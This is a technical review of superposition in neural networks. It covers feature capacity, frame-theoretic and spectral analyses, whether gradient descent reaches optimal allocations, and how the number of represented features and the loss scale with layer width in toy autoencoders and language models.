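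Block size also affects how easily individual neurons can be interpreted. If a layer's features are arranged in opposite pairs, rotating its axes can align each neuron with one pair, so that it responds to only those two features. In a large block, neurons mix many features however the axes are rotated. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggested that the choice of architecture might give some control over how much neurons mix features.

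### The spectral theory of 2026

Ivanov and colleagues built a more general description around F, which frame theorists call the frame operator. F has an advantage over the matrix of dot products, WᵀW, because renumbering the features rearranges WᵀW but leaves F unchanged. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. An eigenspace of F is the set of all vectors that F multiplies by a given eigenvalue, and the eigenspaces are perpendicular to one another.

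Any feature vector can be divided into its components in the different eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues record what share of the squared length lies in each one, and call this distribution the feature's spectral measure. The capacity is then

C_i = ‖w_i‖² / (average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares)

For the vectors at 60 degrees, three quarters of each vector's squared length lies in the direction with eigenvalue 3/2 and one quarter in the direction with eigenvalue 1/2. The average of the eigenvalues, weighted by these shares, is 1.25, and its reciprocal is the capacity, 0.8.

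They proved that if the capacities add up to exactly m, each represented feature lies in a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. This restates the 2022 block theorem, which Scherlis and colleagues had also expressed in terms of singular values, the square roots of these eigenvalues. Grouping features by eigenvalue can be coarser than grouping them by block. For example, if 30 dimensions hold 30 opposite pairs of unit vectors, all the pairs have an eigenvalue of 2, so F is twice the identity and has only one eigenspace. The separate pairs have to be identified from the dot products.

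That trained networks come close to full capacity is an observation, from the 3,200 autoencoders described earlier. Since the totals fell slightly short of m, the theorem for exact equality doesn't strictly apply to them. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also proved bounds for networks that nearly fill the budget. If the total is 99% of m, features whose capacity is at least 10% below their leverage score can account for at most 10% of the total leverage. And if a feature's components lie in eigenspaces with eigenvalues between λ₋ and λ₊, its capacity falls below its leverage score by a fraction of at most

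((λ₊ − λ₋) / (λ₊ + λ₋))²

For the vectors at 60 degrees, the bound on the shortfall is 25%, and the actual shortfall is 20%. If the eigenvalues lie between 1.8 and 2.2, the shortfall is at most 1%. A network can therefore use almost its whole budget even when its features are spread over several eigenspaces, so a total near m is weak evidence for exact geometric shapes.

Ivanov and colleagues also used all 3.3 million feature vectors from these runs to test the prediction that, within a cluster of features, capacity rises in proportion to squared length, with a slope of 1/λ. The fit was closer when features fired often. Sparser features spread over more eigenspaces, which is consistent with the slightly lower totals.

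Ivanov and colleagues classified the shapes using association schemes, a tool from combinatorics that sorts pairs of objects into classes in a regular way. In a pentagon, for example, pairs of different corners fall into two classes, neighbours and non-neighbours, and the dot product between their vectors depends only on the class. In a simplex (an opposite pair, a triangle, a tetrahedron or their higher-dimensional equivalents), all pairs of different corners belong to one class. They proved that a cluster has the geometry of a given scheme exactly when the eigenspaces of its matrix of dot products match those of the scheme.

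This is a test for a proposed shape, but it does not show that training must produce a symmetric one. The four vectors at 0°, 90°, α and α + 90° form a tight frame for any α, but they match an association scheme only at special values of α. Ivanov and colleagues also write that d + 1 features forming a tight frame in d dimensions must be a simplex. For unit vectors, some of the vectors may have to be reversed to give a simplex. For example, two identical unit vectors on a line form a tight frame but not a simplex. The formal version of their result excludes this case by also requiring the vectors to add up to zero.

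They showed that for symmetric tight frames of equally sparse features, gradient descent in very small steps does not move features between eigenspaces. This could help explain why training would keep such shapes, but they only hypothesise that the shapes are stable, meaning that training would restore them after a small disturbance. Recovering the complete geometry from F also depends on near-full capacity, which they have verified only in toy models.

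### Leverage as an alternative measure of capacity

The alternative definition of capacity that Scherlis and colleagues suggested is the leverage score itself:

C̃_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_i

One way to compute a feature's leverage score is to stretch and rotate the layer until the feature vectors' squared projections sum to 1 in every direction, then take the squared length of the feature's transformed vector. Leverage scores add up to m whenever the vectors span the layer, so almost any matrix uses the whole capacity budget under this definition. The two vectors at 60 degrees now have a capacity of 1 each.

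The two definitions agree exactly when the matrix is efficient, and they differ most for nearly parallel vectors. If two unit vectors are 1 degree apart, each has a leverage of 1 but a C_i close to 1/2. Leverage is 1 because the best linear readout can still separate the features perfectly, though its readout vectors must be about 57 times as long as the feature vectors, which would amplify any noise in the layer by the same factor. As the angle shrinks to zero, C_i approaches 1/2 smoothly, but leverage stays at 1 until the vectors coincide, then drops to 1/2. Scherlis and colleagues mention such discontinuities as a drawback.

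In their quadratic model, both definitions give the same best allocation, but they were unsure whether the marginal returns also agree and left open which definition would be more useful in realistic networks. Leverage has the advantage that the budget always balances, even within a group of features perpendicular to all the others. For the same reason, it can't be used to detect a wasteful arrangement.

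*Emergent phases of superposition* uses leverage to study large networks, but first scales every represented feature's vector to unit length, so its measure depends only on direction. For two opposite vectors of lengths 2 and 1 on a line, C_i and ordinary leverage are both 0.8 for the longer vector and 0.2 for the shorter one, while the rescaled leverage is 0.5 for each. The paper describes its measure as an upper bound on the 2022 dimensionality, citing Ivanov and colleagues, but they proved the bound for vectors with their original lengths. With rescaling, the bound fails for the longer vector, whose capacity of 0.8 exceeds its rescaled leverage of 0.5. The bound holds when all represented features have the same length, which is approximately the case in the paper's networks with identical features.

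## Whether training reaches the best allocation, 2022 to 2024

The marginal-return conditions describe the allocation with the lowest loss, but gradient descent may not reach it, because it follows the slope of the loss downhill from a random starting point and can stop wherever the slope vanishes. This seemed to make no difference in the quadratic model, where Scherlis and colleagues found that the capacities in trained networks matched their formula. Training was less reliable with ReLU networks, and Elhage and colleagues had to train their two-dimensional models several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. For a variant with five neurons and a ReLU on the narrow layer, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the best one, though typical runs often looked similar.

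### Jumps between arrangements

Elhage and colleagues also tracked the capacity of each feature during training. One run, with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, ended with the features in antipodal pairs. During that run, some capacities jumped and features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps.

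A smaller model had six features in three dimensions, divided into two sets of three, with the features in each set always firing together. Its loss fell in stages, each with a simple change in the arrangement of the vectors. The network first learned a linear solution similar to principal components, then moved to a nonlinear one. Training tended towards an octahedron in which each feature is opposite a feature from the other set, but different runs took different routes to it. These differences are compatible with the optimum account, which describes only the final arrangement.

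Linear networks also learn in plateaus and jumps. Their plateaus lie near saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but moving in some direction still lowers the loss. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, which is noisy because it estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analysed this noise under simplifying assumptions about the weights. They found that it does not fundamentally change the pattern, and that the noise along a feature's direction peaks before the network has fully learned the feature. A linear autoencoder has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so its plateaus only delay reaching the optimum. A ReLU network can also reach a plateau where no small step lowers the loss.

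### The pentagon and the hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied such plateaus in a ReLU autoencoder with six features and two dimensions. They took the limit of extreme sparsity, in which every input has exactly one active feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They derived an exact formula for the loss in this limit and proved that its slope is zero at several regular polygons.

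They compared these polygons by loss and by the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that describes how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss near its value at a given solution. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the loss. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. For the hexagon, only rotating all six vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions change the loss and the complexity is 8.5. A pentagon leaves one feature out. If that feature's bias is negative, its output stays at zero, and small changes to its two weights and its bias have no effect. Excluding these three directions and the rotation, 14 directions change the loss and the complexity is 7.

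| Arrangement | Output for the sixth feature | Loss | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | always 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon | always its mean, 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | depends on the input | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Chen and colleagues used the complexity measure to compare gradient descent with Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning follows no path through the weights. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and raises the probability of those that fit the data. An arrangement that needs less precise tuning occupies more of the weight space, which gives it an advantage when data are scarce. With T training examples, the most probable arrangement is approximately the one that minimises

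T × loss + complexity × log T + constant

where the loss is on a suitable scale and the constant depends on the arrangement. As T grows, the first term outweighs the second, and the balance shifts towards arrangements with lower loss and higher complexity. The theory predicted a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets for each value of T, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

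They then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a square, which holds four features as two antipodal pairs, and 400 others started from weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution at T = 100. The loss levelled off at values that matched the losses of the known polygons. One sequence went from a square to the first pentagon in the table and then to the second. Others moved only between versions of the square.

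Each transition lowered the loss and raised the estimated complexity, so training moved in the same direction as Bayesian learning moves as the amount of data increases. Chen and colleagues proposed that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supported this for all the transitions they observed except two between versions of the square, for which it was inconclusive.

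The converse fails, because they never saw training go from a pentagon to the hexagon, even though the Bayesian distribution already favours the hexagon with 1,000 examples. They thought the transition might still occur, with a low probability at each step.

Their loss formula suggests why it is so rare. If the sixth feature in the second pentagon is given a short vector of length r, the error on inputs where that feature fires falls by about 1.75r², in the same units, but interference from the other five features adds about 3.4r². The first step towards the hexagon therefore raises the loss, even though the hexagon's loss is 22% lower than the pentagon's. This is a case of increasing returns, in which small improvements lead to the wrong allocation.

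This result contradicts the assumption that training reaches the best allocation. How often training falls short elsewhere is less certain, because Elhage and colleagues had warned that optimisation is much harder in two dimensions than in three, and Chen and colleagues did not start their runs from ordinary random weights.

### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that the outcome of training a larger network depended on the training settings. In their main experiment, a fixed random matrix compresses n = 512 features into m = 64 dimensions. Each feature is active on one input in 64, so on average eight are active at once. A layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons is then trained to recover all 512 features. Because the matrix is fixed, training cannot change the features' capacities in the 64 dimensions, only which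 features each neuron responds to.

Jermyn and colleagues presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached almost the same loss, but their neurons responded to the features very differently. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that responded almost exclusively to them. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

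The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases near −1. At first no neuron responded to anything and the gradient of the loss was zero, so they had to shrink the biases slowly until some neurons became active. They turned this shrinkage off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. About 65 neurons still responded to many features at once, and this number grew with the width, from 33 at m = 32 to 130 at m = 128.

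Jermyn and colleagues were weakly inclined to think that these solutions lie in separate basins, regions of weight space with no path of equally low loss between them. If such a path existed, they would have expected the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off.

These ties are consistent with the account that networks allocate capacity to minimise the loss, but that account cannot predict which of two solutions with the same loss training will find. Here, the outcome depended on the learning rate and the starting biases.

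The result differed in a second task, where the network had to output the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but training reached them reliably only when a negative initial bias was combined with a high learning rate or slower shrinkage of the biases. Some runs therefore ended with a higher loss than the same architecture could reach, which again contradicts the assumption that training finds the optimum.

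### Sharing a neuron when there is room

Features can also end up sharing a neuron in a layer that has enough neurons for all of them. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research post by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, traces this to the random weights at the start of training. Their network is a ReLU autoencoder with no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input has one active feature, always with the value 1. The loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the neurons' activity.

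This penalty makes the neurons compete for each feature. Let w_ik be the weight of feature i on neuron k, and let γ be the strength of the penalty. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, a positive weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) w_ik − γ

The first term is proportional to the weight, while the second is the same for every neuron. Weights above γ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²) grow, and weights below it shrink. With γ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.02 when the squared length of w_i is 0.5, and 0.1 when it is 0.9. As w_i gets longer, the threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature. Negative weights behave the same way with the signs reversed. The remaining neuron is usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

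Two features have the same initial winner with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, they interfere, and one or both weights soon shrink to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

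n²/(4m)

For n = 256, the formula gives 64 shared neurons at m = 256 and 4 at m = 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the counts followed the formula, with the factor of 1/4 fairly accurate. The workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), reports that noise in the neurons' activity can also produce shared neurons of this kind.

In a narrow layer, features share neurons because there is no room, and the threshold return μ is positive. Here, the two features on a shared neuron each have a capacity of 1/2 even though other neurons are idle. Moving one of them to an idle neuron would not lower the loss, because the two never fire together, and it would not change the penalty. Extra capacity has no benefit, so μ is zero and the optimality conditions permit either arrangement. Widening the layer reduces this kind of sharing only by making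 collisions rarer. With 256 features, the layer needs about 16,000 neurons before the expected number of shared neurons falls to one.

Like the ties that Jermyn and colleagues found, this result limits the optimum account. It also means that overlap between two feature vectors is not evidence that capacity is scarce. Two features that share a neuron even meet Prieto and colleagues' two conditions for superposition, because their vectors overlap and a ReLU readout recovers both.

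A reader of the post objected that the result depends on features never firing together, and predicted that if features sometimes did, shared neurons would become much rarer and might disappear. The authors agreed that the assumption matters and that they had not tested it, but they expected most unrelated features to fire together so rarely that the competition between neurons would still dominate. When two features fire independently, sharing a neuron adds 2p² to the loss, as in the earlier two-feature example, so separating them reduces the loss, but only very slightly when p is small.

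### Data points that take the place of features

The derivations of marginal returns all use the expected loss over every possible input, but real training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, tested how this affects the ReLU autoencoder. They used a two-dimensional layer and n = 10,000 equally important features, each with a firing probability of 0.001, so about ten are active in each input. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained for 50,000 steps on T examples, for different values of T.

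With few examples, the network memorises its training set. The feature vectors are scattered without order, but the hidden vectors h = Wx of the T training examples form a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues applied the capacity formula to these hidden vectors and found that each example has a capacity of about 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions. With many examples, five features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the other 9,995.

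At intermediate training set sizes, neither the features nor the examples form a clear shape. As the training set grows, the error on new inputs also rises before it falls, a pattern known as double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four training sets at each size to check that the rise was not due to chance. Marius Hobbhahn replicated the work and saw the same pattern with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

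In the original runs, the pentagon appeared at about 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn's replication needed about 20,000, and nobody found the reason for the difference. Jermyn then varied the firing probability and found that networks start to represent features once the training set contains each feature about ten times. At a firing probability of 0.001, that means about 10,000 examples. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights did not change this threshold. The ten-occurrence rule was less exact for wider layers.

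Single examples can also compete with features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn the pentagon, but included one example five times. The repeated example took the place of one of the five features. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network represented five of them and none of the usual features.

A rough comparison of benefits explains when this happens. Suppose active features have a typical strength A. A feature appears in Tp training examples, so representing it gains about ATp. An example that occurs R times has about np active features, so memorising it gains about RAnp. The example wins if

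R > T/n

apart from a constant factor. When T/n was large, the trained networks followed this rule with a factor of about 0.4. When it was small, they needed more repetitions than T/n.

This comparison extends the marginal-return argument by counting training examples, as well as features, as candidates for capacity. The findings of Henighan and colleagues therefore limit the optimum account more than they contradict it. Training can come close to the best allocation for its own examples but remain far from the best one for new inputs. Predictions from importance and firing probability apply only when the training set is large enough, and in these experiments the size needed depended on how often each feature appeared. Even with enough data, the course of training can affect the result. At T = 10,000, some networks trained without repeated examples briefly learned the features but lost them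 by the end of training.

### Learning order behind a fixed bottleneck

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly a network learns features that have to share dimensions. The experiment used 1,024 features whose firing probabilities fall as a power of their rank, i^(−a). The target for feature i is its value multiplied by i^(−b), so later features also matter less to the loss.

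Without a bottleneck, a linear network learns each feature at a rate proportional to how often it fires. Common features come first, and the many rare ones dominate the remaining loss. After a training time t, the loss is proportional to t^(−α), with

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09, so ten times as much training lowers the loss by less than 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues then sent the features through a fixed random matrix into a narrower layer, trained a square matrix inside that layer, and read the result out through the transpose of the random matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Midway through training, α was now close to 1 for every a and b they tried, so training ten times as long left about a tenth of the loss that training could remove. The random matrix mixes common and rare features in every dimension, so the network learns all of them at similar rates. The advantage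 is temporary because the narrow layer eventually limits how far the loss can fall. Their linear theory explains why the rates become similar, but not why the exponent is close to 1, which they found empirically.

The experiment shows that the order in which a network learns its features depends on how their vectors overlap, so a feature that the network learns early does not necessarily have a larger share of the layer. The experiment does not test whether training finds the best allocation, because the feature vectors are random and stay fixed.

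## Networks with thousands of features, 2024 to 2026

In a pentagon or an antipodal pair, each feature overlaps with only a few others, and the sign of every overlap matters. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions and thousands of features, each feature can overlap slightly with thousands of others. The interference it receives is then a sum of many small contributions and behaves much like random noise. The strength of that noise is often enough to predict the loss.

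### A solution that treats all features alike

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, used this simplification to solve the ReLU autoencoder for a large number of identical features, each firing with probability p and taking values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. Their network has separate matrices for writing features into the layer and reading them out. These matrices affect the output only through their product, an n-by-n matrix M of rank at most m. The diagonal entry M_ii is how strongly output i responds to its own feature, and the off-diagonal entry M_ij is how much of feature j leaks into output i.

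Cowsik and colleagues trained networks with 128 to 8,192 features. As n grew, the rows of M became statistically alike. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01, while the remaining entries looked like noise around zero. No small group of overlaps dominated a row, so the total interference on each output was close to Gaussian. Output i then has the form

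ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b)

where a is the common diagonal entry, b is the common bias, and ν_i is noise with standard deviation σ. The loss depends on only these three numbers. Training can choose a and b freely, but the width limits how small σ can be:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature. The second follows from rescaling M so that each diagonal entry is 1 and the trace is n. The squared entries of a matrix with rank m and trace n add up to at least n²/m, so those in an average row add up to at least n/m. The diagonal entry contributes 1, so leakage contributes at least n/m − 1. With 10,000 features and p = 0.005, σ is at least 0.12 for m = 1,000 and 0.41 for m = 100. The second figure is almost as large as the average active value of 0.5.

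The noise reaches this minimum when M is proportional to a projection, which happens if the feature vectors form a tight frame. Each feature then has a capacity of m/n, the equal division that the October 2022 account predicts for identical features with diminishing returns.

Cowsik and colleagues also built such a matrix by hand. They started with a Hadamard matrix, which is a square array of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. They kept m of its n rows and used the shortened columns as feature vectors. A plot of M shows a fractal pattern like a Persian rug, whereas the trained matrices look random. After they tuned a and b, the hand-built network had essentially the same loss as the trained ones. In this setting, the exact arrangement of the vectors hardly affects the loss, as long as it spreads the interference evenly.

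The average number of active features is E = np. When features are sparse and m is much smaller than E, the loss per feature is close to p/3, about the same as from ignoring every feature. When m is much larger than E, the loss per feature falls to the order of pE/m, apart from logarithmic factors. Cowsik and colleagues proved that replacing the ReLU with another decoder that handles each output separately, or only filters some outputs out, would reduce this loss by at most a constant factor, again apart from logarithms. Most of the remaining error is in the values of active features, because the decoder can't separate a feature's value from the noise added to it. Compressed sensing avoids this error by solving for all the features together.

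The equal losses show that training finds a solution as good as the best symmetric one, but treating identical features alike may not always be best.

### Weak and strong superposition

Real features fire at different frequencies. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore studied how the loss of the toy autoencoder depends on its width when some features are much more frequent than others. They distinguished two regimes. In weak superposition, a network of width m keeps roughly the m most frequent features and drops the others. In strong superposition, it represents all the features with overlapping vectors.

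Changing the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, moved the networks between the regimes. In a simplified calculation that assumes plain gradient descent and no interference, a short feature vector grows at a rate proportional to its length times the feature's firing probability, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to its length alone. The vector survives only if the feature fires often enough, so rare features are affected first. Strong decay therefore produces weak superposition, while little or no decay lets rare features keep their vectors.

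The two regimes have different scaling laws, the rules by which loss falls as a network grows. With weak superposition, the loss is roughly the total frequency of the features the network drops. If feature i fires with probability proportional to i^(−α), with α > 1, the total frequency of all features beyond the first m, where m is the network's width, is proportional to m^(−(α−1)). For α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 29%. The exponent depends on the data, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

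With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Random unit vectors in a layer of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Even the best arrangement of n unit vectors has a mean squared overlap of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is also close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Each active feature therefore adds a squared error of about 1/m to every other feature's reading, so doubling the width halves the loss. This holds for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the frequencies change the total amount of interference but not how it depends on m.

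Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on four families of open language models. The last matrix in a language model contains one vector for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as the features and these vectors as the feature vectors. By this measure, the models were in strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on the width m fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would remove about 47% of that part, compared with the predicted 50%.

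The exponent is close to the predicted value of 1, but differs from it by about twice the stated uncertainty. The assumption about tokens is harder to assess. The vocabulary is a list of n known items with measurable frequencies, but hidden layers also carry information such as a text's topic or language, and nobody has a complete list of those features. Squared overlaps near 1/m would also be weak evidence for an optimised arrangement, since random vectors have them too.

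Wider models usually have more layers as well, so a fit to width alone may absorb some of the effect of depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the two effects separately, along with the effect of training time τ:

loss = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that remains at any scale. In their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and estimated only the coefficients. The formula fitted the Pythia models, but they call this evidence on width and depth less conclusive because the models cover a limited range of sizes. The Chinchilla models, which cover more widths and depths, support both terms better. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its data can't show whether a 1/m term or a 1/ℓ term is responsible.

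For the Chinchilla models, the fitted coefficients give an optimal width-to-depth ratio of about 64, at which the width term contributes twice as much loss as the depth term. Any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, so data from well-designed models do not constrain the two terms tightly. The usual explanation of scaling laws, in which models learn features in order of frequency and the data determine the exponent, also remains possible. A fit to 1/m is consistent with interference between features causing the loss, but does not measure that interference.

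### When identical features get different treatment

The symmetric solution and strong superposition both assume that a large network gives every feature a vector. Guo, Liu and Gore tested this assumption in *Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026) on the 10,000 identical features mentioned earlier. An average of 50 features were active per input, with values distributed uniformly between 0 and 2. The network used the same matrix for writing and reading, and every feature started with a random vector of length 1. Training used fresh inputs at each step and no weight decay.

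In narrow layers, the network kept substantial vectors for only some features. As the layer widened, it kept them for more features, and eventually for all of them. Guo and colleagues call these outcomes partial and full representation. Repeating several settings with ten random seeds gave nearly the same loss and fraction of represented features each time, and training for longer changed nothing.

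To count the represented features without choosing a cutoff for length, they used the participation ratio

r = (Σ_i ‖w_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴

If k vectors have equal length and the rest are zero, r equals k. Short vectors hardly affect r. For example, if 3,000 vectors have length 1 and 7,000 have length 0.1, r is about 3,141.

At every width, r was larger than m, so even a network that represents only some of the features doesn't give each of those its own dimension. When features are this sparse, representing one more always reduces the total error. At p = 0.005, placing a new feature opposite one that has its own dimension removes an error of about 0.0066 and adds only about 0.00003.

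Since there was no weight decay, a penalty on weights can't explain the dropped features. Guo and colleagues explain them with an approximation that has only two groups: r features with equal lengths and equal biases, and n − r features with zero vectors. Dropping a feature costs its variance,

(4/3)p − p²

which is close to (4/3)p for sparse features. The 4/3 is the average square of an active value.

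The cost of keeping a feature comes from interference. On average, rp of the represented features are active. Each contributes a squared value of 4/3 times a squared overlap of about 1/m, so the noise has a variance of

σ² ≈ (4/3)rp/m

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.005, there are about 200 inactive features for every active one, and noise on their outputs would add up to a large error. A negative bias of about −σ√(2 log(1/p)) prevents this, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and log is the natural logarithm. At this p, the bias is 3.3 standard deviations below zero, so noise rarely gets past the ReLU.

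As in the pentagon, the bias also lowers the outputs of active features, and longer feature vectors can make up for this only on average. For values between 0 and 2, the remaining squared error is a quarter of the squared bias. Multiplying by the probability that the feature fires gives the cost of keeping it:

(2/3)p²(r/m) log(1/p)

The formula leaves out smaller terms and assumes that the noise is weak.

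### The critical width

The expected total loss over all features is the cost of the r kept features plus that of the n − r dropped ones:

(2/3)p²(r²/m) log(1/p) + (4/3)p(n − r)

The first term contains r² because each kept feature receives interference and also causes it for the others. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = m / (p log(1/p))

as long as this is below n. The number of represented features therefore grows in proportion to the width until it reaches n at the critical width

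m* = np log(1/p) = E log(n/E)

With E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 265. For active values with mean v̄ and variance s², the formula has an extra factor of 4s²/(v̄² + s²), which equals 1 for values spread uniformly between 0 and 2.

At the break-even width, if the network keeps all other features, a feature contributes the same error whether it is kept or dropped. The network still should not represent every feature at this width, because adding a feature also increases the interference on every other kept feature. At full representation, the added interference contributes as much error as the new feature itself, which is why the critical width is twice the break-even width.

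Putting the best r back into the loss gives (4/3)E(1 − m/(2m*)) below the critical width and (2/3)(E²/m) log(n/E) above it:

| Width m | Share of features represented | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 25% | 58 |
| 132 | 50% | 50 |
| 265 | 100% | 33 |
| 530 | 100% | 17 |
| 1,060 | 100% | 8 |

Ignoring every feature gives an error of about 67. Below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to E and depends less on width. Above the critical width, the error comes from interference, grows nearly as the square of E, and falls as 1/m. The scaling above the critical width matches predictions by Cowsik and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

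These formulas are limits for very sparse features, and the features in the example are not sparse enough to be close to that limit. At the critical width, the noise has a variance of 1/4, so it is not weak relative to active values, which average 1. A numerical solution of the two-group approximation, without the simplifications, matches the trained networks much better. In those networks, all features had substantial vectors by m = 350. The limiting formula also predicts a constant 38 represented features per dimension in narrow layers, but the measured number peaked near the transition.

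The dependence on E is better supported than the constant factor. When Guo and colleagues varied E and divided each width by E log(n/E), the transitions lined up. When they increased the spread of the active values, the critical width fell, although the limiting formula predicts a rise. The numerical version correctly predicts the fall.

The approximation also treats interference as Gaussian, but large positive interference was rarer in the trained networks than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Only positive interference can pass the ReLU, so the actual loss was slightly lower than predicted. The opposite pairs of features in the small networks of 2022 relied on the same asymmetry. In the larger networks, the effect weakens as n/m grows.

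The share of represented features reaches 100% without a jump, which physicists call a continuous phase transition. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, found abrupt changes with two features.

The split is hard to reconcile with the results of Cowsik and colleagues, who reported that symmetry emerged across their whole range of p and m/n as n increased. For a fixed p, the critical width is a fixed fraction of n, so larger networks should still drop features if their layers are narrow enough. One difference is that Cowsik and colleagues allowed separate vectors for writing and reading, while Guo and colleagues used the same vectors for both, but it is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

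### What the split implies for marginal returns

Marginal returns that first rise with capacity and then fall would explain why the network keeps some features and drops others, as with the 400 identical features from 2022. This is an inference from Guo and colleagues' formulas, because they do not calculate marginal returns.

The formulas do allow a rough calculation. For features with vectors of length 1, the definition of capacity means that the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to 1/C_i − 1. The noise on feature i therefore depends on its own capacity. When C_i is small, the cost of keeping the feature is about

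(2/3)p² log(1/p) / C_i

The network can always drop the feature instead, at a cost of (4/3)p.

| Capacity | Lowest cost of the feature | Fall in loss per unit of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.013 | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.020 | 0.0044 | 0.11 |
| 0.026 | 0.0033 | 0.13 |
| 0.053 | 0.0017 | 0.09 |

A feature given less than about 0.013 of a dimension is so noisy that the network does no better using it than ignoring it. Beyond that point, added capacity helps a lot at first, then progressively less. The actual benefit curve would be smooth, because a network can make partial use of a noisy reading. The benefit per unit of capacity is highest when a feature gets 0.0265 of a dimension, so the best use of a small budget is to give that amount to as many features as possible and nothing to the rest. A layer of 132 dimensions can serve about 5,000 features this way, and serving all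 10,000 takes 265 dimensions, the same critical width as before.

All kept features have the same marginal return, as the conditions of October 2022 require. But the threshold return μ now behaves differently as the layer widens. Below the critical width, it stays constant at about 0.13, because each new dimension serves about 38 more features at the same benefit. It falls, in proportion to 1/m², only above the critical width, where extra capacity goes to features that already have some. The conditions do not determine which of the identical features the network keeps.

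### Features that fire at different rates

Guo and colleagues also made the firing probability of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^(−ε), while keeping the average number of active features fixed. With ε = 0.2, the most frequent of the 10,000 features fires about five times as often as the average one.

When features had unequal probabilities, narrow layers mainly represented the frequent ones, and rarer ones gained vectors as the layer widened. Representing every feature required a wider layer than with equal probabilities, because dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, while a rare feature that is kept still receives interference from all the frequent ones. At the same width, the loss was lower than with equal probabilities. In a narrow layer, this is partly because the dropped features are the ones that fire least.

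Among the represented features, the more frequent ones took up more of the space, as measured by the leverage of their rescaled vectors, but their vectors were shorter. A feature with more space receives less noise, so it needs a less negative bias and therefore less extra vector length to offset that bias. In these networks, a longer vector thus indicates a rarer feature among those represented, although a vector near zero still means that the network has dropped the feature.

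Equalizing marginal returns gives a rough estimate of how much more capacity a frequent feature should get. If interference comes from all features alike, the loss from feature i is roughly proportional to p_i/C_i, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and the marginal return on its capacity is roughly proportional to p_i/C_i². Setting these returns equal across features makes C_i proportional to the square root of p_i, so a feature that fires four times as often would get about twice the capacity. In the quadratic model, the capacity of sparse shared features is instead roughly proportional to p_i when they are equally important. The square-root rule is an inference, and trained networks may not follow it exactly.

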